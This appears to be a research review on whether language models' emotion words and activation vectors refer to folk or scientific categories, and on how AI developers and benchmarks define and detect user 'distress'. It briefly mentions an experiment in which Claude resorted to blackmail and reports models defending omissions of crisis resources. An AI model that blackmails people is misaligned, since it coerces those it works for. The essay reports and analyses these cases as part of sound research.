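A state that occurs only in the presence of fear could never represent fear by mistake, so representing something must take more than occurring only when it is present. Dretske and Ruth Millikan therefore also appealed to function. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, including pellets thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap represents food because that state helped the frog's ancestors survive when food was there. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it misrepresents the pellet as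 food.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these ideas to language models. They hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. For example, a woman might write about how a dog frightened her, and a model that learns from millions of such accounts may develop activations that carry information about frightened people. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions, but that this doesn't imply that a model has a mind or understands language.

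The same activations also carry information about many other things. Imagine 100 passages with high scores on a fear vector, of which 97 contain words typical of frightening stories, 92 describe a danger and 88 describe a frightened person. If the vector referred to whatever it correlated with best, it would refer to the vocabulary. The vector's function is supposed to determine which correlate it refers to, so its reference depends on what training selected for.

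Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next token. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the vectors of a model with only this training represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training shifts what they represent towards human beliefs. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. If so, the "afraid" vector may represent what people believe about fear rather than fear itself.

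*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary system, SmartCredit, that learns from millions of old cases to reproduce the scores human assessors gave. It gives a customer called Lucie 550 out of 1,000, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. If the assessors habitually underrated people like Lucie, SmartCredit has either misjudged her creditworthiness or correctly predicted what an assessor would have said. The second description fits better on a functional account, because training rewarded predicting the assessors' scores. Cappelen and Dever instead follow Kripke and explain the score's meaning through the system's causal history.

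The functional account favours a folk category to the extent that writers and raters sort emotions in everyday terms. But training could also favour finer divisions that no writer has in mind. A story about a driver who flinches from a lorry usually continues differently from one about a woman worrying about her pension. Representing the two states separately could improve a model's predictions, even if every writer called both fear.

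On this account, a vector has a function only if training shaped it for some use. An emotion vector is an average and could just be a by-product of other things the model represents. However, the blackmail experiment is evidence that Claude uses the "desperate" direction.

### Whether a model can borrow reference

Mandelkern and Linzen compare a sentence about Peano from a person named Luke with an ant trail in the sand that happens to spell out the same words. Luke's sentence is about Peano, unlike the trail, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model learns from text that the same community wrote, so its lack of contact with Peano doesn't by itself rule out that it refers to him. By the same reasoning, a model could refer to fear without ever having been afraid.

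Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to the community. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate. "Mad", for example, usually means angry in American English but often means insane in British English, and a model learns from both.

Cappelen and Dever think that reference requires no beliefs or intentions. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Their proposal works better for names than for emotion words. Peano is presumably the main source of what people write about Peano, but much writing about fear is fiction, and its immediate source is what its writers believe about fear.

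Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowing a word takes an intention. Kripke himself required the person who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Their argument has roughly these steps:

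1. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the same word can express different things.
2. The speaker's intentions are needed to determine which of these she expresses.
3. Language models don't have such intentions, even in an implicit form.
4. The outputs of language models therefore have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second step with an example. Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so they think her statement is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that it is false, because she meant the animal.

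If the argument is right, the word "fear" in a model's output refers to neither a folk category nor a scientific one. Readers give the word a meaning by treating the text as though a competent speaker had written it, and most would give it the everyday meaning.

The third step is the weakest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true of the vector a model starts with, but attention then changes it according to the context. In Claude's later layers, for instance, "happy" and "not happy" had very different scores. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also define implicit intentions modestly, as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and steering experiments provide evidence of such connections. They would reply that a model's representations concern only tokens, not the things words stand for.

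Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer a different defence of models' words by imagining a community whose language looks just like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. However, this doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer, because the people on Earth and Twin Earth also had the same beliefs, and their words referred to different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this kind of externalism, so they need their separate argument about intentions.

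Koch argues that the intention Kripke requires ensures continuity with earlier usage, which someone breaks by reusing a name for an aardvark. People need to intend to match others' usage only when they first pick up a name such as "Obama". Afterwards they usually say it without that intention, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. In Koch's view, models have no intentions, but developers build them to use words as the training texts do, and this ensures continuity instead.

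Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), considers this argument needlessly controversial. He objects that models don't use words just as people do, since a model can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that a model needs to continue people's practice of using a word but doesn't need to share their abilities. Green proposes instead that respecting a language's grammar is enough, as when someone repeats a Swahili sentence without knowing what it means. Koch objects that even this requires an intention to speak Swahili. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but still holds that the model's outputs can be true or false.

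Koch's explanation fits the aardvark case well, and it makes borrowed reference plausible for models. But a developer could train a model to depart from ordinary usage, for instance by using "anxiety" only for the clinical disorder. The model would then follow clinicians' usage, so what its emotion words refer to may depend on its later training as well as on the text it first learned from.

### From the word to the vector

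This dispute concerns the words in a model's replies. Even if "afraid" in a reply refers to fear, it doesn't follow that the emotion vector does, because nobody utters the vector or passes it on.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) proposes that reference involves a referential profile, an organised set of abilities to identify something, distinguish it from other things, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Rhee thinks philosophers have too often pictured reference as a hook between one word and one thing. A speaker may think of Paris as a capital city in one conversation and as the home of the Louvre in another, but she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas in both.

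On Rhee's account, a model gets a derivative version of such profiles from people. Events affect what people do and write, their writing shapes the model's parameters, and these determine its activations. The model then gives each possible next token $v$ the score

$$z_v = \langle h, e_v \rangle + b_v ,$$

where $h$ is the final activation, $e_v$ is a learned vector for the token and $b_v$ is a constant. The angle brackets stand for the same multiplication that gives a text's score on an emotion vector. If a fear vector at this last stage points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "afraid", then moving an activation along it makes the model more likely to write "afraid".

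Rhee takes steering as evidence that models use such profiles. For example, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought up the bridge in its replies. Rhee thinks the profiles for emotions follow how people express and interpret emotional attitudes, and that these profiles aren't feelings.

The proposal helps explain how a direction could contribute to a word's reference, but it doesn't settle what "fear" refers to. The different ways of identifying Paris all lead to one city, which people can check their claims against, but emotion researchers dispute whether the different ways of identifying fear lead to any one thing. Steering doesn't settle which category a model's concept of fear refers to, because a steered model could write fearfully whether its profile followed the everyday category or a narrower one.

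### The deference argument

A model might sort cases as ordinary speakers do and still refer to a category that science has yet to discover, just as people once referred to H₂O without knowing any chemistry. The argument for this has three premises:

1. In a model's replies, "fear" means what it means in English.
2. English speakers defer to science about "fear", using it for whatever category scientists find behind the typical cases.
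3. Science will settle on one such category.
4. Therefore, a model's word "fear" refers to that scientific category, even when its judgements follow everyday usage.

The first premise holds only if models can borrow reference from human speakers. Even then, science would determine what the model's word refers to only as far as it determines what the English word refers to.

The second premise is doubtful for "fear". Someone who can't tell elms from beeches will usually let a botanist correct her. But if a neuroscientist told the shopkeeper that he had never been afraid of the tax inspection, because a certain circuit in his brain had been inactive, he would probably reply that she was studying something other than fear. People do accept some corrections about their emotions. A man who thinks he is having a heart attack may believe a doctor who tells him it is panic, but the doctor is correcting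 him about his own case, not about what counts as panic.

People can accept a scientific classification without changing how they use a word. Most cooks know that botanists class the tomato as a fruit, and they still call it a vegetable. People may treat "fear" the same way. Other emotion terms could differ, since many people would let a psychiatrist tell them what counts as depression. Researchers could test each word by asking speakers whether they would withdraw a claim after learning how experts classify the case.

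Emotion experts disagree about their categories, unlike botanists classifying elms, which is a problem for the third premise. A speaker who defers to experts about what "fear" refers to would get different answers from Panksepp, Barrett and LeDoux. LeDoux reserves "fear" for the conscious feeling, so his category would include much of the speaker's own.

A defender could reply that "fear" refers to whatever science eventually finds fear to be, just as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew its chemical composition. Current disagreement about what fear is would then not be an obstacle, but the typical cases of fear would still need to have one thing in common.

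### If there is no single kind

Most researchers expect that what English speakers call fear has more than one underlying mechanism. If so, what the word refers to depends on which precedent it follows.

Griffiths compares emotion to jade. The word "jade" has split reference because people kept using it for both minerals after scientists told them apart. If "fear" is similar, it refers to both the hiker's fright and the shopkeeper's worry, and the model's word would refer to the folk category. But some discoveries lead people to stop applying a word to certain things. Pyrite looks like gold, but people who learn that it is a different substance conclude that it was never gold. If nearly all typical cases of fear shared one mechanism, speakers might similarly decide that the exceptions were never fear.

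The word "phlogiston" has a meaning but refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists used it for a substance that burning things were supposed to release, but no such substance exists. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains such cases through Frege's distinction between sense and reference, which allows "the current king of France" to be meaningful although it picks out nobody. If "fear" meant "the one mechanism that causes trembling, flight and the feeling of danger", and there were no such mechanism, nobody would ever have been afraid. This is hard to believe, so the meaning of "fear" probably depends less on a theory than the meaning of "phlogiston" does. A technical term such as "the affect program for fear" could refer to nothing while "fear" still referred to something.

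Finally, reference may be indeterminate. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that this was true of the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. The theory of relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which doesn't depend on how fast it is moving, from its relativistic mass, which does. Some of what Newton believed about mass is true only of rest mass, and some only of relativistic mass. Field argued that nothing in Newton's usage made his word refer to one and not the other, and that it partially referred to both. On this view, a sentence is true if true on every candidate reference, false if false on every candidate, and otherwise neither.

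We can apply the rule to "fear", with LeDoux's threat response and conscious feeling as the candidates. In the table, we assume that the hiker jumps before he feels anything and that the shopkeeper's worry doesn't involve the threat response.

| Sentence | If "fear" is the threat response | If "fear" is the feeling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climber frozen in terror on a ledge feels fear. | True | True | True |
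| The hiker is in a state of fear as he jumps. | True | False | Neither |
| The shopkeeper is in a state of fear as he lies awake. | False | True | Neither |
| A bored commuter is in a state of fear. | False | False | False |

If a model's use of "fear" took its reference from English, it would have the same indeterminacy. Applying the word to the climber would be correct, but there would be no fact about whether applying it to the hiker was correct. Partial reference fits "fear" less well if ordinary speakers confidently count both the hiker and the shopkeeper as cases of fear, because their usage would then be more like that of "jade".

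### What each account implies about a model

At present, a word such as "fear" more likely refers to a folk category than a scientific one. On these accounts, it would refer to a scientific category only if the typical cases shared an underlying nature, speakers deferred to experts who agreed with one another, or training rewarded a scientific division of emotions.

The accounts also differ in how much we can learn about reference from a model's activations. Activations matter most on the functional account. On the historical account, we can learn little from them, because two identical models could refer to different things if their training texts had different origins.

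Researchers could test for deference by telling a model that experts classify a case differently and checking whether it changes its judgements about new cases. A model may agree with any user who contradicts it, so the test should include equally firm corrections from non-experts.

| Account | What a model's "fear" refers to | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The folk category, or the model's own variant if its beliefs differ from people's | Its judgements about typical, borderline and unusual cases; for a vector, which new texts resemble its examples |
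| Historical, through samples | A scientific category if the original cases share a nature; otherwise a folk, split or indeterminate one | The origin of its training text; its judgements show only how often it is right |
| Historical, through deference | The experts' category if speakers defer and experts agree; otherwise probably the folk category | Whether later training changed how it uses the word, and whether it gives experts' corrections special weight |
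| Informational or functional | Whatever training selected the state to track, such as wording, people's beliefs about fear or a narrower kind of state | Texts that separate these candidates, the training objective, and steering |
| Intention required | Nothing, unless the model intends to use the word as others do; readers usually supply the folk category | Internal states that work as such an intention |

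## The different things called distress

Experts in different fields use the word "distress" for different things, so someone who defers to experts about its meaning has to choose which ones. Emotion researchers can use it for a region of feeling, survey researchers for a score on a questionnaire, and psychiatrists for one of the criteria for a diagnosis. AI developers often use it for signs that a user may be in danger. Asking which kind of distress a model detects makes sense only after separating these uses.

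### Six definitions

In everyday English, a distressed person is suffering or badly upset. The word can cover fear, pain and grief, although Shaver and colleagues classify it under fear, with "worry" and "dread". Like other folk categories, distress has clear cases, such as a lost child crying in a shop, and borderline ones, such as someone who is worn out but composed. The word can also mean being in danger and needing help, as when a ship is in distress, whether or not anyone aboard is upset.

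Distress can also be a kind of core affect. On Russell's circle it has an angle of 135°, halfway between arousal at 90° and misery at 180°. With pleasantness on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical, this direction is

$$(\cos 135^\circ, \sin 135^\circ) \approx (-0.71,\ 0.71),$$

so a distressed person is as activated as she is displeased. Grief that leaves someone still and silent lies further round, near misery or depression. The angle doesn't say how strong the feeling must be, and Russell's circle has no threshold for that.

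In survey research, psychological distress usually means a score. Ronald Kessler and colleagues published two questionnaires in 2002, the K10 and a shorter version, the K6. In the K6, people report how often in the past 30 days they felt:

- nervous
- hopeless
- restless or fidgety
- so depressed that nothing could cheer them up
- that everything was an effort
- worthless

Each answer scores from 0 ("none of the time") to 4 ("all of the time"), so totals range from 0 to 24. In the United States, the usual cut-off for probable serious mental illness is 13, and some researchers count 5 to 12 as moderate distress. The K10 adds four questions, about feeling depressed, tired out for no good reason, too nervous to calm down and too restless to sit still. Its answers score from 1 to 5, so totals range from 10 to 50. Australian surveys commonly treat 16 to 21 as moderate distress, 22 to 29 as high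 and 30 or more as very high, though other countries and clinics use different bands.

Both scales measure distress over a month, so a man who was well until this morning but has been terrified since might answer "a little of the time" to two of the K6 questions and score 2.

Psychiatrists use distress as a criterion in diagnosis. For many disorders in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the symptoms must cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" in social life, work or some other important area. This keeps ordinary shyness, for instance, from counting as a disorder. The manual gives no score at which distress becomes clinically significant, so the clinician has to judge. A patient can also meet the criterion through impairment alone. For a manic episode, the manual requires marked impairment, a need for hospital care or psychotic symptoms, but not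 distress.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) defines a crisis as an acute state of "severe psychological distress or elevated risk" that may need urgent support. Because of the "or", a person at risk can be in crisis without feeling bad. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz et al., 2025) defines a crisis without reference to feelings, as a situation in which the writer is at risk of serious harm and may need professional help.

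Expressed distress, the last of the six, means signs of distress in what a person writes, whether or not she is distressed. It is the only one a reader can observe directly in a chat, but readers still have to decide whether despairing words count when the writer is obviously joking.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

The sleepless user who says that everything is fine is one hard case, and six others are useful:

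- An office worker writes, "This spreadsheet makes me want to die lol."
- A widow asks for recipes for one and mentions that she still lays the table for two.
- The user who felt invincible after two nights awake wants to drive around the clock.
- A woman happily planning a weekend away mentions that her partner hit her on Tuesday.
- A novelist, pleased with her morning's work, wants help with a suicidal character's monologue.
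- A frightened man asks what to do because his brother says he can't go on.

The table applies the definitions to these people, assuming that the descriptions are accurate. Some of the entries are open to argument.

| Case | Ordinary speech | Core affect | K6 or K10 | Clinically significant distress | Crisis or risk | Expressed distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sleepless user | Disputed | No, if as calm as he sounds | Probably low | Unclear | Possibly | Hardly any |
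| Joke about the spreadsheet | No | No | Low | No | No | In the wording only |
| Quiet grief | Yes, for many speakers | No, too little activation | Possibly high | Depends on severity and duration | No | Faint |
| Elation in mania | No | No, pleasant | Mostly low | No, but there may be impairment | Yes | No |
| Cheerful woman with a violent partner | Only in the sense of danger | No | Low | No | Yes | No |
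| Novelist | No | No | Low | No | No | Yes, from the character |
| Man worried about his brother | Yes | Yes | Depends on his month | Not shown | The brother, not the user | Yes |

The widow could reach the American cut-off of 13 on the K6 and still be too subdued to count as distressed on Russell's circumplex. She would score 13 if she felt hopeless, inconsolable and as if everything was an effort "most of the time" (3 points each), worthless "some of the time" (2), and nervous and restless "a little of the time" (1 each).

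The manic driver shows that two versions of one scale can give different results. If he was restless all the time and had none of the other feelings, he would score 4 out of 24 on the K6. On the K10 he would get 5 points for each of the two questions about restlessness and 1 for each of the other eight. His total of 18 is moderate distress by the Australian bands, and only his restlessness raises it above the minimum of 10. The Australian Psychological Society cites a description of mania that includes increased energy and a reduced need to sleep, so a high score for restlessness would not be surprising.

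For a developer, the largest difference is between the last two columns. A detector that responded to despairing words would flag the spreadsheet joke and the novel, but would miss the driver and the woman whose partner hit her. A perfect detector of danger would flag the driver and the woman, but not the joke or the novel. Its developer would also have to decide whether a message about somebody else's danger counts.

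### What OpenAI and Anthropic look for

OpenAI described its October 2025 update as a way to recognise distress more reliably. The company estimated how often three narrower kinds of conversation occurred.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
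| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

None of these categories is distress in the ordinary sense. The first would include the elated driver, and a user who is very attached to ChatGPT may feel content. OpenAI left out depression as a separate category, saying that its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases, so the widow would not appear in the table, however unhappy she was. The two suicide figures measure different things, because the one for messages includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. We can't add up the three rows, because some users fall into more than one.

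OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector with invented error rates catches 90% of them but also flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about six users correctly and ten wrongly, so the number of flagged users would be more than double the true figure. OpenAI says that it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, but it published its estimates without error rates.

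News reports made the figures sound more certain. The Australian Psychological Society carried an article that converted the percentages into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, under a headline about one million users "in mental distress". OpenAI had reported only indicators in conversations, and the larger figure was for possible suicidal planning or intent.

The clinicians who advised OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable. Two raters tossing coins would agree half the time, and OpenAI describes the reliability as only "fair". The clinicians weren't judging whether users were distressed, so the figure doesn't measure whether they would identify the same users as distressed.

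OpenAI has since changed what it detects, but its later accounts contain no new prevalence figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that checks for risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others across several messages, and sometimes across separate chats. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. An ordinary request can then count as risky because of what the user wrote before. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

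In May 2026 the company also introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person the user has chosen if ChatGPT detects a serious safety risk. When NPR (2026) reporters asked ChatGPT about the feature, the chatbot at first suggested they were thinking of another app, then replied that the feature was not for general stress. NPR still relied on the 2025 data for its estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

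OpenAI's detection concentrates on danger, though the company often calls what it detects distress. In 2025, for example, it began sending some conversations to its reasoning models when it detected "signs of acute distress" (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Its evaluation, however, has broadened. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most tests in this area have focused on emergencies, and presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else.

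Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic, it detects moments when further resources could help, including possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Another Anthropic document also lists users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. Claude.ai then shows a banner that directs the user to human support and can lead to a helpline or a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking.

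Both the novelist and the worried brother could therefore see the banner, and neither banner would count as a false alarm by Anthropic's standard. The classifier is meant to detect when an offer of help would be appropriate, which is reasonable when an unnecessary banner does the user little harm. But the number of banners shown would be a poor estimate of how many users are distressed, and a model trained on such flags could learn to treat fiction about suicide and a suicidal user alike.

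### How benchmark authors define a crisis

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues divide crises into suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviours. An expert panel added the last category because an earlier version missed users who described dangerous behaviour. A seventh label, "no crisis", covers everything else.

Researchers collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets and had four experts, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health work and lived experience, label a sample of 206. The experts agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.553. Depending on the pair, two experts chose the same label for 58% to 72% of the messages.

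The experts disagreed most about anxiety. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis 49.6% of the time. Yet these cases fit Russell's definition best, since a panic attack is about as clear a case of unpleasant, activated core affect as there is. The wording of the category may have contributed to the disagreement. One of its examples is "I had a panic attack in the middle of class", which someone who has fully recovered could write.

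The researchers then chose GPT-4o mini to label a further 2,046 messages, because its labels matched the experts' more closely than those of the other two models they tried. Its average kappa with the experts was 0.645, higher than the experts' agreement with one another. When the model and an expert disagreed about anxiety, the other label was usually "no crisis", as it was when the experts disagreed among themselves. GPT-4o mini labelled 60.2% of the messages "no crisis", 18.6% suicidal ideation and 8.7% anxiety crisis. Only 19 messages involved risk-taking and 21 involved violent thoughts, too few for firm conclusions about either.

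GPT-4o mini also rated replies from five models. It gave the lowest rating, "harmful", to 0.26% of replies from GPT-5 nano and 2.79% of those from Grok 4 Fast, the highest rate of the five. For messages about self-harm, Grok 4 Fast's rate was 17.5%. GPT-4o mini rated no replies to anxiety crises as harmful. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

This taxonomy has no category for mania, psychosis, grief or domestic violence. The manic driver might be classed under risk-taking, but the researchers describe that category as behaviour that often serves to relieve emotional pain or punish oneself, which doesn't fit him. The woman whose partner hit her would probably be classed as "no crisis".

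Byun and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. Their benchmark of Reddit posts, 600 of them for testing, has seven crisis categories: active suicidal ideation (with a plan, preparation or clear intent), passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment. The last four concern what someone else does, usually to the writer. The cheerful woman would clearly count as being in crisis, but a panic attack, a manic episode or alcohol withdrawal would not count as a crisis. The researchers say they wanted to capture high-risk situations "rather than generic emotional distress". They also told annotators to label only the writer's own experiences, so the worried brother's message would count as no crisis.

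They also marked each crisis as past or ongoing. Of the 484 crisis labels in the test set, 209 (43%) concern past crises. Someone who describes an assault from ten years ago may still be suffering badly, or may have recovered and be writing to encourage others, but the label would be the same in either case.

On this test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 82.2% of posts and GPT-5 for 81.8%. A majority vote that also included Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84.5%. These scores may be slightly too high. Four mental health professionals labelled the posts, mostly with one person per post after the early rounds, and a psychologist later rechecked 131 of the 600 because their labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude. Correcting these labels could remove disagreements with the models but not add any. Nobody rechecked the remaining posts in the same way for mistakes that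 the models shared.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 recent models respond once a user is in crisis. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. The 23 kinds of conversation include suicide planning, psychosis and eating disorders, but also grief, loneliness and "masked distress", so the benchmark covers much that the other two leave out.

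For each conversation, a clinician revised a list of criteria that a model had drafted, and gave each criterion a weight. A reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns. In one sample, acknowledging the user's pain has a weight of 12 and naming a crisis line has a weight of 18. If these were the only criteria, a reply that acknowledged the pain but didn't name a crisis line would score 12/30, or 40%. The best model scored 88.4% overall and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' example answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria.

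The main finding concerns replies that recognised the crisis and still fell short. Rein and colleagues took the conversations in which a model met every criterion for identifying the user's distress, and calculated

$$G = P(\text{at least one resource criterion missed} \mid \text{every identification criterion met}).$$

A resource criterion is a specific form of help that the clinician asked for, such as a particular crisis service. Across all models, G was 35.3% (12,824 of 36,337 replies). Even the strongest model left out at least one of these forms of help in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognised the crisis.

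Most of the users in this third were still offered help, but it was incomplete or generic. The researchers examined 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to a human, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and 5.5% offered nothing. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had suggested help earlier but did not repeat it in the final reply, which was the only one that counted.

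Some omissions may also reflect disagreement about what a reply requires. When the researchers showed models their own reply next to one that met the missing criterion, the models often preferred their own, even though they could usually tell which reply met the criterion once they had read the criterion. In 39.4% of the coded explanations for resource criteria, the models explicitly defended the omission. This comparison can't determine whether the clinician or the model had the better judgement, which is a clinical question.

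The clinicians disagreed most about identification. Three of them checked a sample of replies and gave the same verdicts on 75.1% of the identification criteria, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of criterion. Agreement was slightly lower where the user stated the distress openly (74.0%) than where it was implicit (79.3%), so subtle messages don't explain the disagreement. Rein and colleagues attribute it to their instructions. If a user hints at an overdose and the model replies, "Please call an ambulance now," some clinicians would say that the model identified the danger because it acted on it, while others would want the reply to name it. The clinicians therefore disagreed about what counts as identification in a reply, whereas the experts in *Between Help and Harm* disagreed about the users themselves.

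DistressBench can't measure false alarms, because every conversation was written to portray someone in crisis. A model that treated the spreadsheet joke or the novelist as an emergency would lose no marks. The conversations are also simulated and in English, with American crisis services as the standard. Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

One incidental result shows a safeguard responding more to agitation and anger than to suicide risk. Claude Fable 5, as the researchers accessed it, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter. They couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service through which they reached it. It left 34.2% of attempts unanswered in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated and 15.3% where the user was uncontrollably angry,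 but only 0.8% in those about suicidal thoughts or about planning and preparing for suicide. Risk still made some difference. Across all kinds of conversation, the filter blocked 17.8% of replies to users who were planning some harm, compared with 2.4% of replies to those who were only contemplating it.

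## Which kind of distress a model's representation follows

The benchmarks score what a model writes to someone in distress. Three studies from 2026 examined models' activations instead. One trained probes for the severity of a user's distress, and another for self-harm. In the third, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how active their emotion vectors were on a message from a user who feels wonderful but may be about to die.

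### A probe for the user's distress

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) studied whether a chatbot offers different support when a user seems more distressed. They took 472 posts from five Reddit communities, including forums for mothers, fathers and non-binary people. A language model cut each post into fragments in the writer's own words, about seven per post. The researchers then sent the fragments one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, as though the writer were chatting, and collected a reply to each, 3,170 from Llama and 3,129 from Olmo.

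Star and colleagues trained the probes on other conversations, half from a collection of emotional-support dialogues and half from logs of ordinary ChatGPT use. They gave a "teacher" language model each conversation up to a certain point, and it used a written rubric to rate the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. The researchers then trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict the teacher's label from the activation at the last token, and combined the three best layers.

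The average F1 score over the three labels was about 0.76 for Llama and 0.70 for Olmo on conversations held back from training. Llama's probe did best on "none" (0.93) and worst on "mild" (0.61).

These scores measure agreement with the teacher, but agreement with people was much lower. The Reddit posts already had severity labels from human readers, and the probe's estimate matched the label for 56.8% of turns. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger errors more heavily, was 0.277. Of the turns from posts that readers had labelled "none", the probe rated only 17.6% as "none", 55.4% as mild distress and the remaining 27% as moderate or above.

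Some mismatch is unavoidable because the readers rated whole posts, while the probe classified the conversation so far. If a post opens with a worry and ends in relief, a reader could label it "none" even though the probe's output was "mild" halfway through. But such cases would have to be very common to explain why the probe's output was so rarely "none".

A separate model labelled the kinds of support in each reply. Llama explained facts or skills, which the researchers call teaching, in 35.8% of replies at the lowest level of estimated distress and 8.3% at the highest. Its rate of validation, which means agreeing with the user's view or conduct, rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. Olmo showed no clear rise in validation. The validation label is unreliable because two human coders barely agreed on it (a kappa of 0.16).

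Star and colleagues consider the decline in teaching their most robust finding because it appeared in both models, though in Olmo it was only 6.8 percentage points. After they accounted for similarity among replies in the same conversation, the decline remained significant in Llama but not in Olmo. The Llama figures also depend on the few turns where the probe estimated no distress.

### The model's own view or the rubric's category

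Star and colleagues describe the probe's output as the model's own construal of the user's distress. In their view, the probe only needs to recover what the model represents as distress, even if human readers would disagree, because that representation is what would most likely influence the model's replies.

But the teacher's labels determined what the probe was trained to detect. If the teacher had rated each user's legal troubles, a probe might have recovered those ratings just as well. An F1 of 0.76 shows that Llama's activations contain much of the information needed to apply the rubric, but not that Llama itself divides users into the rubric's three groups. Star and colleagues caution that a successful probe may read information that the model doesn't use.

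They also write that the probes track the model's own verbal assessments of distress. This would support their claim if Llama and Olmo had each labelled their own training conversations. But they mention only an unnamed teacher model when describing the method.

The rubric was probably the one readers had used for the Reddit posts, since the three labels are the same. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) prints it in full. A post counts as mild if the writer mentions a negative state of her own, such as anxiety, and as moderate or above if that state interferes with sleep, work or relationships, or if she expresses hopelessness or worthlessness, or mentions any thought of suicide or self-harm. The rubric therefore combines expressed distress with elements of the psychiatric criterion and of a crisis, although Aquilina and colleagues say they don't use a clinical definition.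 The sleepless user who says everything is fine would get "none", because he mentions no negative state.

A simpler explanation for part of the probe's success is that it may detect whether someone is discussing a personal problem. Most training conversations labeled "none" presumably came from the ChatGPT logs, where people ask for code, recipes and facts, so the probe could identify them largely by the absence of a personal problem. This would explain why "none" was the easiest label to predict, and why the probe rarely assigned it to Reddit posts about family and relationships. It might also explain the decline in teaching, because people who ask for facts tend to get explanations.

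The overestimation could also come from the teacher. Aquilina and colleagues gave several models the rubric and 1,198 Reddit posts, then compared their ratings with those of readers from the relevant community. On posts that these readers rated as none or mild, the open models agreed with them only 31–44% of the time, mostly because the models rated the distress too high. Olmo 3 7B, one of the two models that Star and colleagues probed, rated 41.1% of all the posts too high. That Olmo overestimates distress when asked directly fits Star and colleagues' claim about the model's own view. But if the teacher also overestimates distress, any probe trained on its labels would learn to do the same.

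A different teacher might have produced the opposite error. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, rated 9.6% of posts too high and 33.7% too low. GPT-5 rated posts too high about as often as too low.

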